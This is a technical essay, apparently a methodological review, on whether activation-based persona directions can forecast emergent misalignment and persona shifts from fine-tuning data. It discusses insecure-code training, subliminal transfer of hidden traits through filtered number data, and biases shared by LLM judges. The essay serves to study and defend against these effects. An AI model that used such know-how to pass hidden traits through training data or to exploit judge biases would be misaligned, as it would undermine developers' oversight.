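The overlap between training data and rubric is the most serious problem, because it would produce the outcome even in a study without a persona direction. The direction only has to score compassionate text above ordinary text to predict that outcome, and the team built it from that same contrast.

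The overlap between contrastive prompts and rubric does much less harm. A direction meant to forecast empathy has to come from some idea of empathy, and if the rubric used a different idea, nobody could interpret a failed forecast. Nor does a common definition create a correlation by itself. If the training data were spreadsheet formulas, defining empathy the same way in the prompts and the rubric would do nothing to make the projection difference match the change in behaviour. (Using one judge both to filter the responses and to score the result is a separate problem.)

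Reusing the extraction questions in the evaluation is a fault, but it is easy to fix. Answers about a friend's lost job share words about sympathy and job-hunting, and some of these end up in the extracted direction. Feng and colleagues therefore use twenty of the forty questions for extraction and the other twenty for validation.

The two halves of the question set still share one definition of the trait, because the same language model wrote both from the same description. If it took empathy to mean expressing sympathy at length, both halves will invite long expressions of sympathy, and the rubric will give them high scores. Psychologists meet the same limit when they correlate the odd and even items of a questionnaire, which tests whether the items are consistent with one another but not whether they measure the right thing. The training data also stays the same however the questions are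 split.

Having a different model write the prompts helps only a little more. When Feng and colleagues replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a Qwen model of about one billion parameters, steering with the resulting directions still scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.60 with Claude's prompts. The directions evidently don't depend much on one model's phrasing, but both models worked from the same trait definitions. The same paper also uses a better test, scoring the steered model on the BFI-44, a standard 44-item personality questionnaire that psychologists wrote long before anyone extracted a persona direction. GPT-4o turned its items into scenarios. For most traits, steering strength correlated above 0.9 with the score on the matching dimension. A fine-tuning study could also use an outside questionnaire to measure its outcome, although it would still need training data that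 don't display the trait.

### Eight datasets and a correlation of 0.99

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model separately on eight datasets. Four consist of replies written to display the trait, and the other four are ordinary.

| Dataset | Displays the trait | Projection difference | Persona shift | Shift forecast by a straight line through all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | 80 | 71 |
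| B | Yes | 10 | 84 | 79 |
| C | Yes | 10 | 76 | 79 |
| D | Yes | 11 | 80 | 87 |
| E | No | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| F | No | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| G | No | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| H | No | 2 | 4 | 13 |

Across all eight, projection difference and persona shift correlate at 0.99. Among A to D the correlation is exactly 0, and among E to H it is 0 again. The whole correlation comes from the gap between the groups. Each group's mean lies 4.5 from the overall mean on projection difference and 38 from it on persona shift, and with 166 and 11,592 as the total sums of squares,

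$$r = \frac{8 \times 4.5 \times 38}{\sqrt{166 \times 11{,}592}} \approx 0.99$$

The numerator contains nothing from inside either group.

The direction did predict something here, since it ranked the right four datasets highest, which a random ranking would do only once in 70 tries. But whoever commissioned the datasets already knew which four those were. Simply labelling each dataset 1 if it displays the trait and 0 if it doesn't gives a correlation of 0.998 with the shifts, slightly higher than the projection difference gives.

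The direction has not predicted any difference between datasets of the same kind. The line forecasts a shift 16 points larger for D than for A, but both shifted by 80 points. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal this, because any seven of the eight datasets still contain both groups and give nearly the same line. Eight new datasets made the same way wouldn't reveal it either.

Reporting the correlation within each group would show whether the direction can rank similar datasets, but four datasets per group are far too few. For four unrelated pairs of normally distributed values, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The zero correlations in the example therefore don't prove that the direction can't rank similar datasets. A team would need about 29 datasets of one kind to detect a true within-group correlation of 0.5 four times out of five.

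Real collections of datasets also fall into groups. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that its medical, sports and financial advice datasets cluster closely together and generally lie far from insecure code. Correct predictions on all three advice datasets may therefore provide little more evidence than a correct prediction on one.

*Knowingly Wrong* shows the opposite pattern. It built twenty datasets of false answers, with five degrees of wrongness in each of mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and projected them onto eight persona directions before training. Within each subject, the projection onto dishonesty rose with wrongness (median rank correlation 0.80), and so did misalignment after fine-tuning. Across all twenty datasets, however, the dishonesty projection correlated with misalignment at only 0.05, because the subjects started from different baselines. The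 correlations for overconfidence and machiavellianism were 0.55 and 0.78. The dishonesty result is still stronger than the one in the eight-dataset example, despite a far lower pooled correlation, because the direction ordered similar datasets correctly. But GPT-4.1-mini had already sorted these answers by wrongness just by reading them, so what the directions detected was visible in the training text.

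### The same text behind two prompts

The direction can also capture differences unrelated to the trait, because the responses that the contrastive prompts produce differ in more than the trait. Nadaf avoids this by running the same response through the model twice, once after a description of the speaker as "dangerously reckless" and once after a description of the speaker as "carefully cautious". A hash of the token identifiers confirmed that the two copies were identical, so any difference in the activations over the response must come from the preceding prompt.

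Nadaf averages this difference over the response tokens, collects the averages for many pairs, and keeps the four directions that account for most of them. Nadaf does this separately in four unrelated subject areas, including code, to get four persona subspaces. To test whether these capture more than a change of manner, Nadaf builds style and topic subspaces the same way. Each type of contrast uses twelve pairs of descriptions, so that none has an advantage in variety.

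The comparisons use a normalised squared cosine. For two subspaces of dimension $k$ with orthonormal bases $U$ and $W$, this is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U^\top W \rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.0008.

The persona subspaces from different subject areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, and the six pairs ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. The style subspaces overlapped more, at 0.801. Nadaf argues that this doesn't undermine the claim that persona is what the areas share, because a formal register looks much the same in medicine as in code, so style would score highly on this measure regardless. It is more relevant that the persona structure lies mostly outside the style structure. The shared persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182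 and the topic core by 0.097.

Those two figures aren't fully comparable with the 0.513, because they describe eight-dimensional cores pooled across subject areas, while the 0.513 describes four-dimensional subspaces from single areas. Dividing by dimension corrects for only part of this difference. The 0.182 is also more than a hundred times the value expected by chance, so some style remains in the persona core, as Nadaf acknowledges.

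Because the control uses only one set of responses, differences in length, vocabulary, subject matter or refusals can't explain the persona subspaces. But the prompt still names the trait with the words "dangerously reckless", and the later test is whether a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers. The subspace might represent recklessness, or it might represent any speaker the prompt describes critically. A contrast between lazy and diligent speakers could separate these possibilities, but style and topic contrasts can't, since calling someone casual isn't a criticism. The control also doesn't affect the training data, so even a perfectly extracted direction could have a correlation of 0.99 on the eight datasets above.

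Researchers can build a direction without naming any harmful trait. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis from 275 roles. A few of these are unsavoury, such as saboteur and smuggler, but no prompt defines misalignment. If projection onto that axis predicted emergent misalignment, a definition shared by predictor and outcome would be a much less likely explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding that distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted harmful answers afterwards. This predictor involves no persona. Prompting a model to act evil gave a different relationship between distance and behaviour, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona.

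### Training data that don't display the outcome

The harder test uses training data that doesn't show the later misbehaviour, and insecure code is the standard example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* includes a sample in which the user asks for a script that fetches alerts from a web address, and the assistant supplies a pattern for deciding which addresses to trust. Nothing in the exchange is cruel or even rude, but one unescaped dot makes the pattern accept "notmycompany.com" as part of "mycompany.com".

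For an evil direction to forecast the effect of such data, the flawed code would have to score higher on it than the secure code the model would have written itself. Activations on ordinary program text would therefore have to carry information about the character of whoever wrote it. The same code would also have to score lower when the request says it is for a security course, since that framing removed most of the misalignment in the original experiments. A lower score is at least possible, because activations over a response depend on the prompt before it, and Nadaf's extraction relies on this dependence.

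Nadaf compared insecure code with an educational version of it, using the first training step as the predictor instead of a persona direction. The step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder on 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. The difference was about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, and a step on harmless chat pushed harder than the step on insecure code. The first step correlated with later movement at 0.77 to 0.80, but this was across test prompts, not across datasets, and Nadaf attributes most of the correlation to some prompts being easier to move whatever the training data. A judge rated 4.5% to 8.0% of answers as misaligned for models fine-tuned on the educational versions, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code, which reversed the ranking predicted by the first step.

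Kowal and colleagues tested an evil direction on four datasets. Two of them, misaligned opinions and bad medical advice, display harm fairly openly, while insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems don't. On the first two, the projection methods worked well and beat classical influence functions. On the mathematics data, the raw projection sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better, but was less reliable than gradient-based methods. So the scores worked less well when the training data looked less like the behaviour under test, as one would expect if much of their success came from recognising the trait in the text. The experiment ranked examples within a dataset, so it doesn't show that the direction can predict which of several harmless-looking datasets will do the most damage.

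Mixed datasets raise a further difficulty. Drake and Eberstadt cite an experiment on GPT-4o in which code had to be about 75% incorrect before emergent misalignment appeared, whereas health advice had to be only about 25% incorrect. A dataset's projection difference is an average over examples, so with a fraction $q$ of incorrect ones it is

$$\Delta p(q) = q\,\Delta p_{\text{incorrect}} + (1-q)\,\Delta p_{\text{correct}}$$

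This changes steadily with $q$, but the behaviour has a threshold that differs between subjects. Even if a direction identified every bad example, predicting the result at 50% would require extra information.

*Knowingly Wrong* also tests data that look even more innocent. Each dataset teaches one false claim, for example that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. In the "instructed" version, the model writing the data was prompted to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. In the "immersive" version, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true. The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning. Both versions taught the same falsehood, but the instructed one caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 claims.

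Screening the text did not predict this. The researchers ran 400 answers from each dataset, for seven of the facts, through Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, and through GPT-4o, instructed to score harm. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset and GPT-4o at most 1.25%, and most datasets scored zero on both. On bad medical advice, the two screens flagged 75.8% and 95.5%. Part of Llama Guard's figure reflects the subject rather than the harm, since it also flagged 18.3% of good medical advice and 48.8% of prudent financial advice, none of which GPT-4o flagged. A classifier that only counted words distinguished the instructed and immersive versions with 89.3% accuracy, but this fell to 59.6% on a fact it hadn't trained on, where guessing would give 50%.

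The persona directions were more sensitive than the text screens. Both versions projected further than matched true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but they scored about the same as each other. The directions therefore separated false answers from true ones without indicating which version would misalign the model more. Sycophancy was the exception, but the researchers find this result hard to interpret because the prompt for the instructed data required the model to assert a claim without qualification, which is already compliant behaviour. Sycophancy, the most consistent direction, may therefore have reflected the instructions that produced the dataset.

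The outcome was partly predictable. In the paper's experiment with the four subjects, the original model's disbelief in the training answers before fine-tuning correlated above 0.8 with later misalignment within every subject.

In subliminal learning, the training data have no visible relation to the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, told a model that it loved a certain animal, had it write number sequences, filtered out anything that referred to the animal, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the numbers. For many animals, the copy acquired the preference. They also extracted a direction for each animal by comparing activations with and without the instruction to love it, and measured how much steering with that direction made the original model favour the animal. Across 16 animals, this steering effect correlated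 at 0.752 with the preference that the copy of Qwen2.5-7B acquired. The preference didn't transfer for the four animals with no steering effect.

The forecast succeeded on data that no reader could have judged. However, the steering effect is computed from the instruction that produced the numbers, not from the numbers themselves, so the forecaster has to know which animal the first model was told to love. Blank and colleagues found that steering along the right direction made a model better at predicting its own number sequences, so the numbers do carry a trace that a direction can pick up. To be useful for screening, a direction would have to identify the animal from the numbers alone.

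Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, object to this dependence on knowing the trait, because a developer who knew what to look for could test for it directly. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same suspect model and compare the changes in its weights. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average change and $S$ as the covariance of the changes across datasets, their estimate of the hidden trait is

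$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks whatever varies from task to task and leaves what the models learned equally from every dataset. The method recovered animal preferences without any labels. It uses no trait description, so it avoids the problem of a shared one, but it requires models that are already fine-tuned, so it can't predict their behaviour before fine-tuning.

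### Screening as a practical use

A developer may not care whether a prediction is surprising. A score that is easy to compute and helps remove harmful examples before training is useful even if a careful reader would have removed the same ones.

Kowal and colleagues found some support for this in real data when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees, of which 2% to 3% is toxic. Training on everything raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the raw projection ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. Smaller training sets were generally safer in this experiment, so a random 5% might have produced part of this improvement.

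It is fair to defend the score as a screening tool, but that defence needs different evidence. A screening tool needs known rates of misses and false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance, and a correlation across eight datasets provides neither the rates nor the threshold. In *Knowingly Wrong*, every sports dataset projected below the overall average on dishonesty, including the most absurdly wrong one, so a threshold at that average would have passed them all. The defence also covers only harm that is visible in the text. A developer who approved a dataset of code or altered facts because the score had worked well on villainous replies would be using it where the evidence for it is weakest.

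## Using the same judge to build the direction and to score the result

Persona shifts are harder to predict when the training data don't display the trait, but a study may still have used the same judge to build the direction and to score the behaviour. If that judge counts some other feature as the trait, the error can make the direction and the behaviour score agree.

### Where the judge enters

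The usual method first uses the judge to filter responses. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted an altruism direction by having Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under five altruistic and five selfish instructions. GPT-4.1-mini rated every response from 0 to 100, and they kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less. The same judge later rated the steered model's answers. They list this as a limitation and a source of "potential circularity and shared biases".

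A judge that scores theatrical answers as more evil than they are can distort both the direction and the outcome, as in the earlier example of curt answers. At extraction, a melodramatic cruel answer passes the filter, while an equally cruel answer in a flat, businesslike tone may fail. A melodramatic kind answer may also get too high an evil score to be included in the good set. The direction then points partly towards theatricality, and the same judge later scores a model that is theatrical but not evil as evil.

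The judge can also influence the choice of layer. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at five layers and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results. They chose layer 20, which averaged 71.4, compared with 56.9 for the next best. With a gap that wide, a modest bias in the judge probably didn't change the choice. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies steering along a single direction, uses a much larger search. For each trait, an optimiser tries 50 combinations of layer and strength, looking for the one with the best judge score. A forecasting study that took its layer from such a search would depend on the judge even if no judge had filtered the responses.

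### How much correlation a shared bias can produce

For each training dataset, let $X$ be the projection difference and $Y$ the persona shift, both scaled to variance one. Suppose each is a sum of the real trait $T$, the judge's bias $B$ and separate noise $E$, all independent and with variance one:

$$X = \sqrt{a_X}\,T + \sqrt{b_X}\,B + \sqrt{1-a_X-b_X}\,E_X$$
$$Y = \sqrt{a_Y}\,T + \sqrt{b_Y}\,B + \sqrt{1-a_Y-b_Y}\,E_Y$$

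Here $a$ is the share of variance that comes from the trait, and $b$ is the share that comes from the bias. The expected correlation is

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y) = \sqrt{a_X a_Y} + \sqrt{b_X b_Y}$$

If the bias accounts for 30% of the variance in each measure and the trait accounts for none, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.30$. Few readers would find that impressive, and with ten fine-tuned models it would reach significance only about one time in eight. To produce a correlation of 0.9 by itself, the bias would have to account for 90% of the variance in both measures.

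Shared bias is more likely to exaggerate a real effect. If the trait accounts for 40% of the variance and the bias 30%, the correlation between predictor and outcome rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The predictor then appears to explain 49% of the outcome's variance instead of 16%.

Only bias that varies between datasets affects the correlation, since adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. The model also assumes that trait and bias are independent. If the cruellest datasets are also the most theatrical, the correlation can't distinguish a direction that tracks cruelty from one that tracks theatricality.

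### When the filter makes little difference

The filter alone may contribute much less than 30% of the predictor's variance. Suppose half of a model's evil answers are theatrical and half are flat, all are equally evil, and the judge gives the theatrical ones ten extra points. If the flat answers average 80 and the theatrical ones 90, with a standard deviation of ten, nearly all of them score above the threshold of 50. The answers kept as evil are then still about half theatrical, as they would be with an unbiased judge.

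If the flat answers average 45 and the theatrical ones 55 instead, 31% of the flat answers and 69% of the theatrical ones pass, so 69% of the answers that pass are theatrical. The filter therefore has the most effect when the model expresses the trait weakly and many answers score near the threshold.

Many models express a trait strongly when prompted to. When Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to show each of 20 traits, from evil to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, the average score was 92.6 for evil and at least 81.8 for every trait. A threshold of 50 would remove few such responses. Robertson and colleagues describe one judge protocol for both building and evaluating their directions, but their formula averages all 500 response pairs without a filter. If the judge's bias accounted for only 5% of the predictor's variance but still 30% of the outcome's, it would add about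 0.12 to the correlation.

However, theatricality can get into the direction without any help from the judge. A model told to be evil may play a cartoon villain, so that all its evil answers are theatrical even before filtering. Sun and Zhang noticed grandiose language when they steered strongly towards altruism, which suggests that their direction included something similar, although strong steering also disrupts text in other ways. Neither a stark contrast between the two sets of answers nor a different judge for the filter prevents this. Extracting the direction from identical text, as Nadaf does, avoids the problem.

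Drake and Eberstadt rely more heavily on labels when extracting the direction, because they use them to sort each answer into the misaligned or aligned group. The labels presumably come from their judge, so anything it wrongly counts as misalignment can become part of the direction.

The bias term in the formula disappears if either $b_X$ or $b_Y$ is zero. A team can rarely prove that its direction contains no theatricality, but it can find a judge that doesn't reward theatricality. A team that can replace only one judge should therefore replace the one that scores the fine-tuned models.

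### What a second judge removes

Suppose a team filters responses with GPT-4.1-mini and scores the fine-tuned models with Claude. This removes any error specific to GPT-4.1-mini, but the two judges may still make the same errors, especially if both are given the same rubric.

Robertson and colleagues, for example, base their rubric for "apathetic" on a definition that includes "prioritizing neutrality and low effort over helpfulness or thoroughness". Any judge that follows this rubric closely may give a short, neutral answer a high apathy score, so trying other judges doesn't remove the problem. Removing it requires a separately written rubric or an outcome that needs no rubric. A study can also use an independent measure but keep the same judge. Feng and colleagues used the independently written BFI-44 questionnaire, but GPT-4.1-mini still scored the answers.

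A judge may also come from the same model family as the model it scores. Drake and Eberstadt use a Qwen3 judge for Qwen2.5 models, and Nadaf uses Qwen2.5-72B to judge Qwen2.5-14B. Such a judge may favour text like its own. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered a general conversation benchmark and scored one another. The Qwen judge ranked its own model joint first, while the panel as a whole ranked it last.

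In a persona study, a judge's preference for its own model family's writing would cancel if it were constant, because the team subtracts the old model's score from the new one's. But fine-tuning might make the model write less like the rest of its family, which could weaken the preference. The score could then change even if the model's character hadn't. A judge from another developer would remove this problem, provided it didn't have a similar preference.

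### Agreement between judges and with people

Several studies have rescored the same responses with other judges or with people.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1-mini and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on 88,000 responses | Correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 between average trait scores for each steering setting |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on steered responses | Average scores within 3.5 points of one another in every condition |
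| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini and three human experts on 200 responses | Average correlation of 0.91 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen3 judge and GPT-4o on 678 responses | 97.8% agreement on misalignment and a correlation of 0.976 on alignment scores |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen3 judge and human scoring on 100 responses | Complete agreement on misalignment |

The checks by Robertson and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues make it unlikely that their main steering effects are artifacts of a single judge. But these checks cover easy comparisons. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the score for "careless" rose from about 1 to 96 as they increased the steering, a change any competent judge would detect. A study that ranks similar training datasets needs judges that agree about much smaller differences.

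Judges that rank responses identically can still disagree about which ones pass a threshold. Robertson and colleagues' three judges gave the same responses average trait scores of 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. A difference of 19 points could decide whether a response passes a filter at 50. The judges chose the same best steering setting for only nine of the 20 traits, and for four traits each chose a different one.

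In the blind human check by Feng and colleagues, the experts couldn't see the steering strength or anyone else's scores. But they used the same scoring instructions as the judge, so the check doesn't test the rubric. Even if the human ratings were perfect, their correlation of 0.91 with the judge's scores would leave 17% of the variance in those scores unexplained. If all of that were bias, and the same bias made up 17% of the variance in the predictor, it would add 0.17 to the correlation between the predictor and the judge's scores.

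When misalignment is rare, two judges can agree on most answers by chance. If each called a random 3% of answers misaligned, they would still agree on about 94% of all answers. The correlation of 0.976 that Drake and Eberstadt report is therefore more informative than the 97.8% agreement. Their human check is small for the differences they study. Complete agreement on 100 answers is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3%, while their LoRA and fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers at rates of 3.4% and 0.3% after insecure-code training. However, judging errors could explain that gap only if the judge erred much more often on one model than on the other.

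Judges can agree almost perfectly and still share a large bias. Suppose 60% of the variance in each judge's scores comes from the trait, 30% from a bias the judges share, and 10% from independent noise. Their scores would correlate at 0.90, the same as if the trait supplied 90% of the variance and there were no shared bias.

Judges from different developers share some biases. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues unrelated to their content, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. They tested seven judges from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Negative cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.35 and 0.65 standard deviations. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the note about reviewers lowered scores by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale.

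These judges scored the quality of answers, not character traits, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to trait scores. A negative change of tone lowered Llama's scores by only 0.07 points, which gives little support to the worry about theatricality. A persona study could still adopt Xu and colleagues' method by writing a theatrical and a flat version of the same cruel answers and having the judge score both. The gap between the scores would estimate the bias directly, which comparing two judges can't do.

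Using several judges can also reduce errors that they don't share. Zhu and colleagues write each score as

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score the panel would give the model, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of question $i$, $\beta_{ij}$ is the variation between answers to that question, $\gamma_\ell$ is the fixed offset of judge $\ell$, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is the remainder. With one answer to each of $n$ questions and one judge drawn at random from the panel, the variance of the benchmark score is

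$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n} + \sigma_\gamma^2$$

Adding questions reduces the first term but doesn't change the judge's offset. With 80 questions, the default, the first term is about 0.04 for the Qwen model and the second, which comes from the judge's offset, is 0.95. The offset accounts for more than 94% of the benchmark variance for all five models at this setting. CyclicJudge rotates the judges through the questions so that each scores an equal share. The average offsets then cancel, and each question still needs only one judge.

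Most of that 94% may be harmless in a persona study, because an offset that is the same for every fine-tuned model doesn't affect the correlation. But the offsets in this experiment depended on the model being scored. The Qwen judge gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, while the Claude judge's averages ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. If offsets varied in a similar way across fine-tuned models, they would change the models' apparent persona shifts. Rotation would reduce this effect by averaging over the judges, but any bias common to the whole panel would remain in $\mu$, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

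### Outcomes that need no trait score

With multiple-choice questions, a program can record which option the fine-tuned model picks, without a judge. The team still has to decide which option counts as evil, so the outcome still depends on the team's definition of the trait. The questions may also measure how the model describes itself instead of what it does, and Feng and colleagues note that the two often diverge. A fine-tuned model could choose the kind option every time and still give cruel advice in open-ended answers.

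Economic games measure a choice that has consequences inside the game. In the Dictator Game, Sun and Zhang gave the model $100 and asked how much it would share with another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when they steered it towards altruism. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the amounts from the answers. Finding a dollar figure requires much less judgement than rating altruism, and a person can easily check it.

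Their results also show that a trait score can differ widely from behaviour. In a game where the model had cost the other player $100 and could make amends, strong steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the amount offered by only 50%. In a version of the Trust Game, the model decided how much money to send to a partner who had betrayed it. Steering towards forgiveness raised the forgiveness rating but made the model's choices less forgiving. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence but proposed cautious transfers of about $30.

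A second judge might not have helped. Sun and Zhang define forgiveness as "responses that emphasize giving second chances", and the answers did emphasise second chances, so the first judge may have applied its instructions correctly. If it did, the mistake was measuring what the model emphasised instead of what it did. Choices in the games are also hard to interpret, because they can have several motives. Steering the model strongly away from altruism also increased its offers in two games, and a forecaster would struggle to say in advance what that meant.

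Log-probability margins avoid scoring new answers altogether. For each question $q_i$, Nadaf keeps a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length, and measures how likely the model is to produce each:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\right]$$

If the margin rises after fine-tuning, the misaligned answers have become more likely relative to the aligned ones. Nadaf prefers this measure partly because the judge uses only about ten different alignment scores. With a cut-off at 30, the misalignment rate largely depends on how often the judge gave one particular score. The margin varies continuously, and its gradient can be computed before training.

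However, a judge had already labelled the answers in each pair as misaligned or aligned. If the judge tended to label theatrical answers as misaligned, the misaligned set would be more theatrical, and fine-tuning on theatrical text could raise the margin without making the model more harmful. The judge's bias would then affect the outcome through the test answers. Bias in the test answers is easier to correct because the pairs stay the same for every model. People could relabel them once, or rewrite them so that both answers in a pair have the same tone.

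The margin can also move for reasons unrelated to harm. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four subjects and another on a matched mixture of benign data. The misaligned half of the margin, the average log-probability of the misaligned answers, rose by 128.2 after the bad data and by 115.2 after the benign data, but the judge rated 26.9% of the first model's answers as misaligned and only 1.0% of the second's. A forecasting study that relied on the margin would therefore need a benign comparison to interpret any rise.

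## Simpler predictors that a persona direction has to beat

Suppose a study avoids the problems described so far by fixing the direction in advance, using training data that don't display the trait, and scoring the outcome with an independent judge. Across forty fine-tuned models, projection difference correlates with persona shift at 0.5. This is clearly above zero, but zero is a weak baseline, because a developer deciding whether to approve a dataset already knows which traits tend to change, how the model behaved before fine-tuning, and what the training text contains. If any of these correlates with the shift at 0.6, the direction may add nothing.

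A more demanding study compares the direction with several simpler predictors.

| Simpler predictor | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| The same guess for every case | The projection carries some information about the shift |
| How often this trait shifts in other fine-tunes | The direction distinguishes datasets, not just common shifts from rare ones |
| A random direction | The result depends on this direction and not on any projection of the activations |
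| Another trait's direction | The direction concerns this trait, not bad text in general |
| The model's trait score before fine-tuning | The direction measures more than the model's room to change |
| A person or language model reading the training text | The activations reveal something that the reader missed |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a random direction can be trivial to beat in one experiment and hard to beat in another.

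### Forecasting from the text and the base rate

Chen, Lee and colleagues tested several of these predictors in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). (The first author, Chen Yueh-Han, is not Runjin Chen, whose group introduced the usual method for persona directions.) Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode meaningfully more common. Ten of the datasets each display one failure mode in one subject, and six contain ordinary questions and answers. The other 16 datasets come from two real collections of training conversations, and most of these 16 have bad examples mixed in.

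To measure the outcome, they gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each, with one misaligned option per question. They count a failure mode as having emerged if the rate of misaligned choices rises significantly and by more than the threshold

$$\tau = \hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average change across six benign fine-tunes of the same model, and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those six changes. $K$ was chosen for each model so that, on average, at most 5% of held-out benign results would cross the threshold. A persona study could use the same rule to separate real shifts from the drift that any fine-tuning causes.

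The test set has 426 questions about the five most capable models, fine-tuned on datasets that the forecaster hadn't trained on. The failure mode emerged in 95 cases. The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same quantity as the AUC in Drake and Eberstadt's classifier test. Pairing each of the 95 cases with each of the 331 others gives 31,445 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the case where the failure emerged, with ties counting half. A constant guess scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

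AUROC measures only how the probabilities are ranked, so Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 25% every time, about the rate in the training cases, would score 0.174.

Language models did poorly when asked directly to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Each of 17 frontier models received 100 training examples, a definition of the failure mode and the target model's starting rate of that failure. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.653. The target models scored 0.448, below chance, when predicting the effects of their own fine-tuning.

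A more structured forecaster did much better, with an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a short report on its harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rates how coherently the data push the model towards each failure mode. To predict a given failure mode, a logistic regression combines its rating, the highest rating for any failure mode, its base rate in other fine-tunes, and its rate in the target model before training.

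Chen and colleagues also refitted the regression with fewer inputs, which shows where the accuracy comes from.

| Inputs | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and score before training | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| Both, plus the highest rating from reading the data | 0.802 | 0.800 |

Each failure mode's base rate alone, which ignores the dataset, beat every directly prompted model because some failure modes emerge much more often than others. The base rate is constant within a failure mode, so it can't rank datasets there. A persona study that pools several traits could have the same problem. If sycophancy shifts easily and the sycophancy direction also tends to give large projections, the pooled correlation will be positive even if those projections don't predict which dataset will cause more sycophancy.

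The AUROC of 0.801 is less precise than its reported standard error suggests, because that error treats the 426 questions as independent when they come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset. When Chen and colleagues split the models and datasets at random 200 times, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. GPT-4o drafted both the test questions and the misaligned training responses, so the reader may have benefited from a shared definition, which can also inflate results for persona directions. Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for open-ended behaviour.

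The study used no persona direction, so it supplies a rival predictor but doesn't show whether directions work better or worse. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) gives a reason to think that activations might predict better on some data. It defines the task as predicting unintended behaviour from signals in the training set that, Chen and colleagues claim, neither frontier language models nor human annotators can effectively identify. They describe a method that averages the model's internal representations of the candidate data and injects the average into the untrained model.

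Chen and colleagues didn't run this method because it needs activations that proprietary models don't expose. The closest substitute they could run was the target model's score before training, which had an AUROC of 0.410 by itself. This is a poor substitute because it doesn't use the training data. But 12 of the 17 models have open weights, so researchers could compute persona projections for them and compare the results with the scaffold on the same questions.

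### The score before training

Used alone, the starting score predicted worse than chance, but adding it to the base rate raised AUROC within a failure mode from 0.500 to 0.700. Chen and colleagues explain that failure modes that often emerge also tend to start higher, which the base rate already captures. Within a failure mode, models that started lower were slightly more likely to show a rise. Chen and colleagues call this pattern largely mechanical, because the outcome is a gain over the starting rate.

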